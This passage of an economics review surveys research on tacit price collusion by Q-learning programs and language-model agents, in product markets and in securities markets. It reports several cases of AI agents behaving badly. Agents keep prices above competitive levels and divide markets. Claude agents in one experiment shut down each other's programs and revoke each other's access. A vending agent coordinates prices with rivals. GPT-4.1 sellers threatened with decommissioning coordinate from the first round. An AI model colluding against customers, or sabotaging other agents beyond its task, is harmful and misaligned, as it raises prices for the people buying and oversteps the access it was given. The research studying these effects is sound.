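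A shopkeeper could write either text without thinking about competition law, yet both led to prices above the competitive level, with 21 runs for each. Under P2, prices averaged about $1.69 over the last 50 rounds and each seller earned 28.6 a round. They would have earned 22.3 under competition and 33.75 in a cartel, so the profit index was 0.55. Under P1, prices were higher, sometimes above the cartel price, and profits came close to the cartel's. The P1 agents already had the information in the P2 reminder. When the researchers asked new P1 agents whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, all 20 answered yes, so the reminder seems to have changed what the agents concentrated on.

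In February 2026 the researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives an index of 0.43. Two sellers who both charged $1.79 would have an index of nearly 0.9, so prices must have varied a lot between runs or between rivals. The tendency was therefore still present after two years of progress in language models, but these agents captured much less of the cartel profit than GPT-4 did with the same text.

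GPT-4 agents given a third text were told that earlier profit is better than later profit. In theory, this should make collusion harder if the agents discount the future heavily enough. Prices averaged $1.685, practically the same as under P2, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. Fish and colleagues suspect that mentioning the future, even to play it down, drew more attention to it.

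They also had GPT-4 agents bid against each other in a first-price auction for an item worth the same to both. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both to bid the full value and earn nothing. They told agents either that lower bids mean lower payments or that higher bids win more often. Agents told about lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, and those told about winning more often earned 0.6%. A perfect cartel would bid almost nothing and take turns winning, for an average of 50% each, so the first group's index is about 0.23. The collusion was weaker than in the pricing market, but it still cost the auctioneer 23% of its revenue.

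### Replacing the agent's notes

GPT-4's notes from the pricing runs contain 88,419 sentences. Only 239 of them mention a price war, and 221 of those are about avoiding one, with 60% coming from P1 agents. This suggests that the agents kept prices high to avoid price wars but doesn't prove it, because a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it produced its answer.

To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They went back to a point in a finished run, say just before round 7, and kept the price history. They replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence from another run, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops that could start a price war. The agent then chose its price again, and they compared it with the price from the original run. They did this 3,024 times, for rounds 2 to 13.

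The implanted warnings raised prices by 3.9 cents on average. Deleting the old notes could itself have affected prices, but implanting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 3.8 cents, so the content must have mattered. The warnings raised prices more for P2 agents (5.8 cents) than for P1 agents (2.0 cents), perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.

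So writing about price wars leads these agents to charge more, but it probably explains only part of the result, since P2 sellers charged about 22 cents above the competitive price.

Whether the agents punished each other is less clear. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price responded to its rival's last price. Among P1 agents, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its price by about 1 cent in the next round, and the response would grow to about 2 cents if the first seller stayed low. The response was even smaller among P2 agents. At a shared price of $1.80 in this market, a lasting price cut is profitable unless the rival matches about two thirds of it, so matching one fifth would not deter a seller from cutting. The estimates average over many ordinary price changes, and a large cut might provoke a stronger response. But Fish and colleagues relied on these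 price records and the notes, not on deviation tests, so their evidence of punishment is weaker than the evidence for Q-learners.

### Markets that mix Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek

In Fish and colleagues' experiments, both sellers ran on the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied what happens when they don't. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds under a shortened version of P1, using the cheapest model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level available. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the cartel price $2.05. These are the averages for the last 50 rounds, with 20 runs for each market:

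| Models running the four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 |
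| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 |

The GPT-only market had the highest prices of all, despite a negative index, which would normally suggest fierce competition. Its sellers mostly followed a rule of staying near one another's prices, and in 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted up to between $2.80 and $3.20. So many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Two GPT sellers were also enough to keep most mixed markets from settling.

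In the other markets, the outcome depended on where prices started and when they stopped moving. Gemini sellers opened at $3.00 and Claude sellers at $2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude sellers hardly changed them. Because Gemini started and stopped highest, it raised prices in the markets it joined. Its market with DeepSeek reached 0.73, while the average of the two models' single-model markets was 0.48. Claude lowered its prices further along with its rivals, and its market with DeepSeek reached only 0.33, below their single-model average of 0.52.

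Mixing models therefore doesn't reliably protect customers. Across all the runs, mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the market with one of each model differed significantly from its single-model counterparts, and only on one of two tests. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

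The seller that led prices up gained less than its rival. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. That 6-cent difference gives the cheaper seller about 27% more sales and 18% more profit. DeepSeek earned more than its partner in every pairing, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT came last. Economists know this pattern from human industries, where a price leader keeps prices up while its followers undercut it slightly and take the customers.

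The followers could do this because the leader rarely responded. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. A seller that dropped from the cartel price to $1.50 while the other three kept their prices unchanged would have increased its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. The high prices seem to have lasted because hardly any seller tested them, and a rival willing to experiment could probably have brought them down. That explanation fits the broad definition of algorithmic collusion much better than the one based on punishment.

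Sellers who buy the same model may still have an advantage in coordinating prices. Two Gemini sellers start at the same price without any contact, while two Q-learners have to find a shared high price by trial and error. Starting at the same price can also hurt sellers. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, every seller stayed at $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. Fish and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could carry information between sellers if its developer trained it on the sellers' conversations with it. They excluded their own queries from training to rule this out, and they leave open how serious the concern is.

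### Patience, missing data and extra sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one difference between the sellers at a time. They used a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in the same two-seller market as Fish and colleagues, with ten runs per condition. When the prompt gave both agents a discount factor of 0.95, the agents settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price, after about 195 rounds. With a discount factor of 0, they settled at the competitive price of $1.47. Unlike GPT-4 with the vaguer wording, this model responded to the weight it was told to give the future, though a discount factor of 0 is a much stronger instruction than a preference for earlier profit.

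When only one of the two agents had a discount factor of 0, the price fell to $1.62. It fell to $1.58 when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. In one of those runs, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 throughout. Its rival tried $1.65, got no response, and ended up at $1.55, taking some of the other agent's customers. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't match an increase or be sure when the rival has made a cut.

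Against Q-learners, the language model's prices never settled within 1,000 rounds and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues conclude that different kinds of algorithm can't interpret each other's signals. The result for the Q-learner that was still learning may have a simpler explanation, because 1,000 rounds is very few for Q-learning. Under the exploration settings described earlier, it would still be choosing almost entirely at random.

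Differences in model size mattered much less. When a model with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, the price settled at $1.78, although it took more than twice as long to get there. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

Adding sellers weakened collusion, but less than the published percentages suggest. Three identical agents charged $2.00, four charged $1.63, and with five the lowest final price was $1.51. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with a competitive price of $1.47, which puts the last two only 11% and 3% above the benchmark. But $1.47 is the competitive price for two sellers, and it falls as more enter. It is $1.33 for four sellers, according to Lee's figures, and the same demand formula gives about $1.31 for five. Four sellers therefore charged about 23% above the competitive price, and five charged at least 15% above it. For three sellers, the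 formula gives a cartel price of $2.00, the same price the agents charged.

### What the software shows the model

The rest of the pricing system can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and most standard learning algorithms eventually set prices near cost. In one set-up, the agent saw the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a price every round. In the other, it received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and didn't see its rival's prices. It assigned a probability to each possible price, and a program used these probabilities to draw the price. The second set-up is cheaper to run because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

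Two agents with the full record kept prices high and left consumers 15% of the total gains from trade. Two agents with summaries moved close to the competitive price, and consumers kept 95%. To find out which difference was responsible, the researchers changed the features separately in a market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the cartel level. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the record with a summary each roughly halved the price index. All the changes together reduced the index to 0.13. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

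But hiding prices does not always make sellers compete. Bichler and colleagues paired a Gemini 3 Flash agent that had the full record with another that saw only its own results. The first kept returning to a high price. The second raised its own price because it was still making sales, and usually stayed below the first, which sometimes undercut it for a while to win customers back. Prices averaged 0.26, in a market where anything up to about 0.13 counted as competitive and the ceiling was 0.36. When both agents could see prices, the average was 0.356. In tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, two agents without reasoning charged the ceiling price and shared the profit equally, but with reasoning switched on, one of them took 96% of the profit. Each of these results comes from a single run.

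A language model can also lead much simpler software to high prices. In another single run, the rival followed a fixed rule that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From round 3 the agent matched the rule's price exactly, so customers split evenly and both sellers made sales. The rule then raised its price another step, and the agent followed. By round 21 both prices were at the ceiling, and the rule's owner would not have known that anything was being coordinated.

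Firms have reasons to adopt these agents even if the agents never raise prices. Over 2,000 rounds, agents with summaries earned 71% to 72% of all profit against several standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting the algorithms while they were still exploring. Customers benefit from the lower prices at first, but this success could fill a market with agents that behave differently once they face each other. The agents don't beat every algorithm. One that used its rival's prices to calculate what every other price would have earned made 71% of the profit against an agent with the full record.

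### Dividing a market

Rivals can also collude by dividing markets between them. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, summarised by Lee, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that each chose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the good its rival made more cheaply.

Some of this is ordinary specialisation, but an example shows how it can harm customers. Suppose the price of each good is 100 minus the total quantity of it produced, and each firm's unit cost is 40 for its cheap good and 50 for the other. In the one-round equilibrium, both firms make both goods, the price of each is about 63, and each firm earns 722. If each firm makes only its cheap good, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900. Production costs fall, but customers pay more because each good now has only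 one producer. Either firm could earn another 100 by also producing 10 units of its rival's good, so this specialisation isn't an equilibrium of a single round.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded and committed sabotage. According to a Chinese summary of the research, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), agents competing on price colluded through public signals, without communicating directly.

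The sabotage happened in a different experiment, which 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026) covers in more detail. Three agents running on the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program in a different language, and only one version could be used. None of them knew about the others. When their work disappeared, they treated it as deliberate obstruction, shut down one another's programs and revoked one another's access. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and with Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. The experiment involved no prices, but it shows that agents running on the same model don't automatically cooperate when only one of them can succeed.

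### When sellers can send messages

Most of these experiments prevented the agents from communicating with each other, but agents in a real market might be able to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. The agent proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that collusion could be more pronounced in practice than in their own experiments.

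Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, measured how messages between sellers affect collusion. In a double auction, the format that stock exchanges use, buyers and sellers both post prices. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. All ten agents ran on GPT-4.1 and traded for 30 rounds. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message a round.

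Sellers who could message each other planned together more, asked for more, and moved their asking prices closer together. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, but the sellers' total profit was lower, at $451 instead of $613. Since they earned more on each trade, they must have made far fewer trades, roughly half as many by these averages, apparently because buyers refused to pay the higher prices. Profits varied so much between sessions that the difference may not be real, but there is no sign that messages made the sellers richer.

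The benchmark here is also weaker than in the pricing experiments. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies halfway between the two valuations. But with five buyers and five sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would let everyone trade, so a price above $90 could just mean that the sellers bargained harder. The messages and the increasingly similar asking prices are better evidence of collusion than the price level.

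The choice of model affected prices somewhat, but a threat in the prompt affected them more. Sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised more readily and traded at $88.63 on average, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1 sellers facing the same mix of buyers. When the prompt included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy profit margins, GPT-4.1 sellers began coordinating from the first round and the average trade price rose to $96.26. Their total profit was only $378, because the threat gave them a reason to keep prices high but not to sell more.

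## Trading algorithms as informed speculators and market makers

In most of the pricing experiments, each seller could see exactly what its rival charged. Traders in a securities market usually see only the asset's price, which moves with their rivals' orders and with the orders of people who trade for unrelated reasons. This makes it harder for trading software to notice that a rival is competing harder, or to find out whether doing the same would be profitable. Informed traders could still earn more as a group by trading less on what they know, and market makers could earn more by keeping the spread wide.

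### Why informed traders hold back

Most research on informed trading starts from a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Suppose an asset will soon pay $11, but only the informed traders know this and everyone else expects $10. The informed traders send in their orders at the same time as noise traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the payoff, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total and sets the price:

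price = expected payoff + λ × (units bought − units sold)

The price impact λ is how much each extra unit of buying raises the price. It is positive because heavy buying suggests that someone has good news about the asset.

Suppose the payoff is d dollars higher than expected, two informed traders buy x and y units, and each unit bought raises the price by λ dollars. The first trader earns (d − λ(x + y)) × x on average. Buying one more unit earns the gap between payoff and price, but it also raises the price of the trader's other units. The first trader's best order is therefore (d − λy) ÷ (2λ). In the Nash equilibrium, both traders place their best order and each buys d ÷ (3λ). A cartel would buy d ÷ (2λ) in total, or d ÷ (4λ) each.

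If the payoff and the noise traders' total order both have a standard deviation of 1, the market maker's best λ against two competing traders is √2 ÷ 3, or about 0.47. With λ held at that value, these are the results when the payoff is $1 higher than expected:

| | Units each trader buys | Rise in price | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 | $0.67 | $0.236 |
| Cartel | 0.53 | $0.50 | $0.265 |
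| One trader leaves the cartel | 0.80 and 0.53 | $0.63 | $0.298 and $0.199 |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. A trader who breaks away earns another 12.5%, while the one who keeps to the small order loses a quarter of its profit. If the market maker knew about the cartel, it would raise λ to 0.50, and the cartel would earn only 6% more than competing traders.

Punishing a trader who breaks away by placing a larger order would be difficult, because traders can't see each other's orders. The larger order raises the price by an extra 12.5 cents, which is hard to detect when noise traders typically move the price by 47 cents in either direction. Reducing the noise would not help. If noise orders were ten times smaller, the market maker would make λ ten times larger and the informed traders would cut their orders to a tenth, so both price changes would stay the same.

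### Two Q-learners that know the payoff

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) adds investors who ignore information. They sell more as the price rises above its usual level and buy more as it falls below. They could be pension funds hedging a risk, or private investors who follow price patterns. If there are many of them, they take the other side of most informed orders, and λ depends mainly on them rather than on what the market maker infers.

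In the main version of the model, each unit ordered moves the price by about 0.2 cents (λ ≈ 0.002). For each dollar by which the payoff exceeds its expected value, each informed trader would buy about 167 units under competition and 125 in a cartel. A trader who left the cartel would move the price by an extra 12.5 cents. If noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 units, they typically move the price by a fiftieth of a cent, so the trader's larger order is obvious. If they have a standard deviation of 100 units, they typically move the price by 20 cents and can easily hide the larger order.

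The researchers replaced the two informed traders with Q-learners. In each period a new asset appears, both programs observe its payoff and choose one of 15 order sizes, and the asset pays out. Each program bases its order on the current payoff and the last period's payoff and price. These form 3,100 possible situations, so its table has 46,500 entries, one for each pairing of a situation with an order size. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Each session continued until both programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods, which took between 20 million and about 50 billion periods.

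The programs earned more than the competitive profit at every noise level. The profit index averaged about 0.75 with noise of 0.1 units, fell as noise increased, then rose again once noise was very high.

An index of 0.75 means only about 10% more profit than under competition, even though it sounds close to a full cartel. The formulas above imply that two equal traders with that index would place orders about halfway between the competitive and cartel sizes. The price would then move 58% of the way to the true payoff instead of 67%. The remaining error would be a quarter larger than under competition, so in this market the pricing error grows by a larger percentage than profit does.

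### Punishing a price move

When noise is low, the programs behave much like the Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues studied. Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, which raised its profit and lowered its rival's. In the next period both programs traded aggressively, and both earned less than usual.

The programs were reacting to the price, so they also punished each other for price moves that neither had caused. The researchers added an unexpected noise order of varying size. When it equalled 0.25% of an informed trader's usual order, the programs didn't respond on average. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both programs traded more aggressively, by about the same amount each time. The response was strongest in the following period and much weaker in the one after. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which traders cooperate until the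 price crosses a threshold and then compete for a while, even though they can't tell who or what moved it.

Two controls suggest that this punishment keeps profits up. Removing the last price from the programs' memory reduced the index to zero. Making the programs less patient also lowered it, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

The programs reach this strategy in stages. While they explore at random, large orders earn more on average, so both start by trading aggressively and prices move a lot. They then learn that periods after a large price move bring low profits, because both are competing. This lowers the profit they expect from large orders placed after a modest price move, since such orders lead to a large move next. Their estimates for small orders have hardly changed since the early exploration, so small orders eventually look better and both programs switch to them. Small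 orders then do earn more, so the programs keep using them. Even this kind of collusion therefore starts with an out-of-date estimate, although accurate estimates later sustain it.

### Giving up on large orders

The same punishment cannot work when noise is high, because a program can infer little about its rival's order from the last price. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively in that market, it gained at the other's expense, but the other did not respond at all. How patient the programs were also made almost no difference. Yet profits were still well above the competitive level.

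Dou and colleagues attribute this to over-pruning, in which the programs abandon large orders after bad luck and never correct the mistake. In the market where λ is 0.002, suppose the rival buys 125 units and the payoff is $1 higher than expected. Buying 125 units earns $62.50 on average and buying 167 earns $69.40, about $7 more. But typical noise raises or lowers the profit by $25 on the smaller order and $33 on the larger one.

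When a program overestimates an order's profit because of early luck, it keeps using the order, and later results correct the estimate. After bad luck, the estimate drops below those for other orders and the program stops using that order, so only occasional exploration can correct the mistake, and exploration fades over time. As a result, only underestimates last. They are most common for large orders, because the profits on those vary most, so the programs end up behaving as if they were risk-averse, although they aren't programmed to be.

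Over-pruning also occurs at any level of noise when few investors ignore information. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the market maker and the informed traders adjust to the amount of noise, so the price stays equally hard to interpret.

A lower learning rate reduces the bias by averaging each estimate over more past results. At the lowest rates the researchers tried, the index in the noisy market fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. They found that one trader could gain by adopting a lower rate while its rival kept a high one, but if both lowered their rates, both ended up worse off. Programs that could choose their own learning rates settled on high ones. Competing firms would probably not keep their rates high, since each would have an immediate reason to switch to a lower one.

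The effect of adding traders is less clear. With low noise, the index fell once there were more than about four traders. Dou and colleagues report that it rose with high noise and call this consistent with their theory, but the theory predicts a fall.

### Who loses, and whether this is collusion

With low noise, each program earned about 54 per period, almost all from the investors who ignore information. With noise of 100 units, those investors lost 88 per period and the noise traders lost 20. With noise of 250 units, the noise traders lost 125 and those investors gained 16. The programs would have earned about 49 each by competing, so most of these losses are not due to collusion.

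Other people lose too when prices are less informative. For example, a company whose shares are mispriced may raise money on the wrong terms. The researchers also found that the market became less liquid, so ordinary orders moved prices more. In Kyle's original model, this is the rise in λ from 0.47 to 0.50, which makes every order more expensive, even for traders with no private information.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. In their definition, traders collude if they earn more than in the competitive equilibrium and if each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by trading differently.

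Brown is right that this is not the everyday meaning of collusion, or what competition law normally requires. The objection is more convincing for over-pruning, which fits only the broad definition of algorithmic collusion and would be better described as a "shared mistake". Price-trigger strategies also fit Harrington's older definition, because they punish a rival for competing. But the evidence for punishment depends on the set-up, and Tran and Yu's re-test found that Q-learning traders mostly did not punish.

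Training time is a more practical objection. Dou and colleagues suggest treating each asset as an option or future about to expire. Contracts that expire daily would give about 250 periods a year, so even the shortest training sessions would take 80,000 years. Firms could train their software on many contracts at once or in a simulator, but the punishment would then have to work against a rival trained elsewhere. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and note that real trading programs may not use Q-learning. The objection matters less for over-pruning, because less training usually leaves more mistakes uncorrected, though not necessarily mistakes that favour small orders.

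Real firms would also use different programs. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein explains that similar algorithms make collusion easier but are not necessary for it, and the index stayed high for many pairs with different learning rates. Aldridge points out another problem with similarity. A market can produce sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent. But programs that have learned from similar data may all make the same error, in which case the errors don't cancel out.

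### Market makers and the clients who know more

Unlike an informed trader, a market maker is at a disadvantage because some of its clients know more than it does. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $4 or nothing. A client values it at its true worth plus or minus a personal amount, typically about $5, and buys if the price is below that valuation. At a price of $2.68, the client buys 60% of the time when the asset is worth $4, but only 30% when it is worthless.

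Two thirds of the sales therefore involve the valuable asset, so the assets sold are worth $2.68 on average, not $2. This tendency to sell mostly when the asset is worth more is called adverse selection. At a price of $2.68, the market maker breaks even. Competition between two market makers should push the price down to that level, because the client buys from the one with the lower price.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) let two Q-learning programs set prices for a million clients in a row, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The programs could choose from 139 prices between $1.10 and $14.90. The design ruled out tacit collusion because the programs had no memory of earlier prices or trades, so neither could punish the other for undercutting.

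In every experiment, both programs ended up at the same price, which was always above $2.68 and averaged $4.97. At a shared price of $5, each program earned an average of 30 cents per client, although either one could have earned 59 cents by charging $4.90.

The programs fail to learn this because the results of undercutting vary so much. At $4.90, about 70% of clients buy nothing. When a client does buy, the market maker earns 90 cents if the asset is worth $4, and $4.90 if it is worthless. The standard deviation of the profit is about $1.30. (The paper gives 1.71, but that matches its variance for a market without adverse selection.) Each program tries each price about 90 times through random exploration. Even a plain average of 90 results would typically be off by about 14 cents, half of what undercutting gains.

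Learning becomes harder as prices fall. At a shared price of $3.50, undercutting by 10 cents would gain only about 11 cents per client, while the results would vary almost as much as before. The programs also explore less and less. Prices therefore levelled off after falling over roughly the first 20,000 clients.

A rival's experiments with prices also make it harder for a market maker to learn what to charge. When Colliard and colleagues fixed one market maker's price at $5, the other learned to charge $4.90, but its average price reached that level only after about 46,000 clients.

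The programs competed harder when their clients were better informed. The researchers compared this market with one in which clients bought just as often but their decisions did not depend on the asset's worth. Without adverse selection, the competitive price is $2. The programs charged less than they did with informed clients but kept a larger profit on each sale. More of their sales involved the worthless asset, on which the full price is profit. This made profits more variable and the benefit of undercutting harder to detect. Prices also moved further from the competitive level when clients' personal valuations differed more.

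Letting the programs explore for longer did bring prices closer to the competitive level. But exploration costs a firm money while it lasts, and once one program learns to undercut, its rival eventually cuts its price too. Colliard and colleagues found that market makers who could choose how much their programs explored would limit exploration. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that the programs might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly, by which time the market would have changed.

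This mechanism is most plausible where dealers answer private requests for a price, as they often do for bonds. On an exchange with a public order book, a market maker can see its rivals' prices and the trades it missed, so it could work out what a lower price would have earned. Similar calculations lowered prices in Asker and colleagues' experiments and removed the bias in Tran and Yu's.

### More rivals, smaller price steps and sudden volatility

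In the standard theory, two market makers are enough for full competition, but with Q-learners, prices kept falling as the number of market makers rose from two to ten. If five of them share the clients at $5, each earns only about 12 cents per client, while one that undercuts the others still earns 59 cents. The gain from undercutting is larger than with two market makers, and the profit from staying at $5 varies less, so the programs learn sooner that undercutting is more profitable.

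Regulators often try to increase competition by reducing the tick size, the smallest step by which prices can differ. The United States recently cut it from a penny to half a penny for some stocks. In the experiments, reducing the tick from $1 to 10 cents made prices less competitive, and reducing it further lowered prices only slightly. A smaller tick lets programs undercut each other by smaller amounts, but it also gives them more prices to test, so they test each one less often. When Colliard and colleagues had the programs explore more to compensate, smaller ticks led to lower prices. The effect of a new tick size therefore depends on whether firms adjust their software to it.

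The programs also respond unevenly to changes in risk. After training, the researchers widened the gap between the asset's two possible values from $4 to $7 for the next 1,000 clients, which made adverse selection more costly. The quoted spread, measured here as the price minus the asset's average value, rose from about $3 to almost $4 within a few hundred clients. When the researchers instead narrowed the gap to $1, the spread did not change, even though adverse selection became much less costly.

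By then the programs had practically stopped exploring, but they were still updating their estimate of the profit from the price they charged. Unexpected losses lower that estimate until a higher price looks better. Unexpected profits raise it, so the programs keep the current price. Clients therefore pay more when trading becomes riskier, but don't pay less when it becomes safer.

When two clients arrived before the asset's value became known, the programs correctly raised their price after the first client bought and lowered it after the first client declined, but they raised it too much and lowered it too little. On average the second client paid more than the first, while competing market makers would have charged the second client less. The programs had fewer chances to learn about each situation that could follow the first client's decision.

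### Selling a large position at the same time as a rival

Neural networks can handle more complicated trading problems than a Q-learning table. One is optimal execution, in which a fund has to sell a large position within a fixed time without lowering the price too much. If two funds are selling the same stock, each wants to sell before the other pushes the price down, so both sell too fast at the start. Both would do better by selling at an even pace.

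Suppose two funds each have 100 units to sell over ten periods. Each unit sold by either fund lowers the price of current trades by 0.2 cents and all later prices by 0.1 cents. Under a standard formula for the competitive schedule, each fund sells about 19 units in the first period and 4 in the last. This schedule costs each fund about 5% more than selling 10 units in every period.

In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) varied the information available to the selling programs. Programs given only the current state of the market stayed close to the competitive schedule, and designs that made the price more prominent did not change this much. When the programs could also use recent prices and their own earlier trades, their costs fell below the competitive level much more often, and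 stayed there. With this history, each program could in principle work out from past prices what its rival had sold.

Their follow-up, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), tested whether the programs punished each other. The researchers trained ten pairs with proximal policy optimisation, the method that had produced high prices without punishment in Frick's pricing market. All ten pairs had lower costs than the competitive benchmark, but none had costs as low as those of selling at an even pace.

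To find a profitable deviation, the researchers trained a new program against a rival that always followed the average learned schedule. They then forced one program in each original pair to copy the new program's first trade, and let it trade freely afterward. Its rival sold more than usual in periods 2 to 5 and less later, which lowered the price while the deviating program still had units to sell. In every run, this cost the deviating program more than it had gained.

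The researchers found that the rival could have earned more with a schedule that did less harm to the other program. This suggests that it was punishing the other program, not just selling faster to protect itself from the falling price. On average, punishing left the rival about as well off as not punishing.

This is better evidence of punishment than most studies of neural networks offer, but the market made it unusually easy for each fund to infer the other's trades. The researchers set random price changes to practically zero, so any unexpected move revealed what the other fund had done. Dou and colleagues' results suggest that punishment should be possible in such a market and that realistic noise might eliminate it. Each pair also trained on 40,000 complete sales, which would take about 160 years at one per trading day.

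### Other studies of competing market makers

Studies of market makers outside Colliard and colleagues' set-up are harder to compare because each changes several features of the market. Cont and Xiong studied learning dealers that bear inventory risk but face no informed clients. Koulouris and Campajola list this study among those that found supracompetitive outcomes. Cartea and colleagues also examined tick size, but without adverse selection and with market makers whose services were not identical. Because neither study includes informed clients, neither tests the explanation based on noisy feedback from them.

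*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) reports competition without collusion. One of its programs captured most of the orders and narrowed the average spread, which helped customers. But the researchers trained it in a zero-sum setting, where it gained only from its rival's losses, and two such programs have nothing to gain from cooperating. A program that pursued its own profit also won the largest market share, but did less harm to its rivals. The main risk in that market seems to be dominance by one program rather than a cartel. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), by contrast, points to persistent overpricing by adaptive agents.

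### Evidence from real markets

None of these studies shows collusion between learning programs on a real exchange. Dou and colleagues mention a remark by Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but cite no data for it. They also cite work by Chen, Peng and Zhou suggesting that AI-driven trading earns most of its profit from private investors who follow price patterns. The same kind of investor loses money in the low-noise simulations, but a well-informed trader would profit from such investors even without collusion.

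Brogaard and Garriott's study of Canadian stocks comes closest. It found that spreads narrowed gradually as more high-frequency market makers entered, as they did with Colliard and colleagues' programs and contrary to the standard theory. But this pattern doesn't show that the firms used learning algorithms, and other differences between the firms could also explain it. The uneven response to volatility would be a more specific sign of learning algorithms, especially if it appeared only where firms are known to use them.

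Collusion between informed traders would be even harder to detect from market data. In Kyle's model, small orders can come from a cartel with valuable information or from competing traders with less valuable information. An outsider can see the orders and prices, but can't work out how much each trader would have traded under competition without also knowing what information that trader had at the time.

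## How competing trading algorithms can destabilise prices

Besides colluding, trading algorithms can cause crashes and bubbles, even when each follows a rule that makes sense for its owner. They may sell because others have sold, make the same mistake at the same time, or learn to push a price up together and sell before it falls.

### Selling because others sold

Many sensible rules tell a trader to sell after a price falls. A fund that has borrowed money to buy shares may have to sell some when they lose value, and a market maker may sell when it has bought more than it wants to hold. Suppose each fall in the price leads to sales that cause another fall half as large. A 1% shock then becomes

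1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 1% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2%

If each fall were 0.9 times as large as the one before, the same shock would lead to a total fall of 10%. If the ratio were 1 or more, prices would keep falling until someone who doesn't follow such a rule started buying.

The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

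| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
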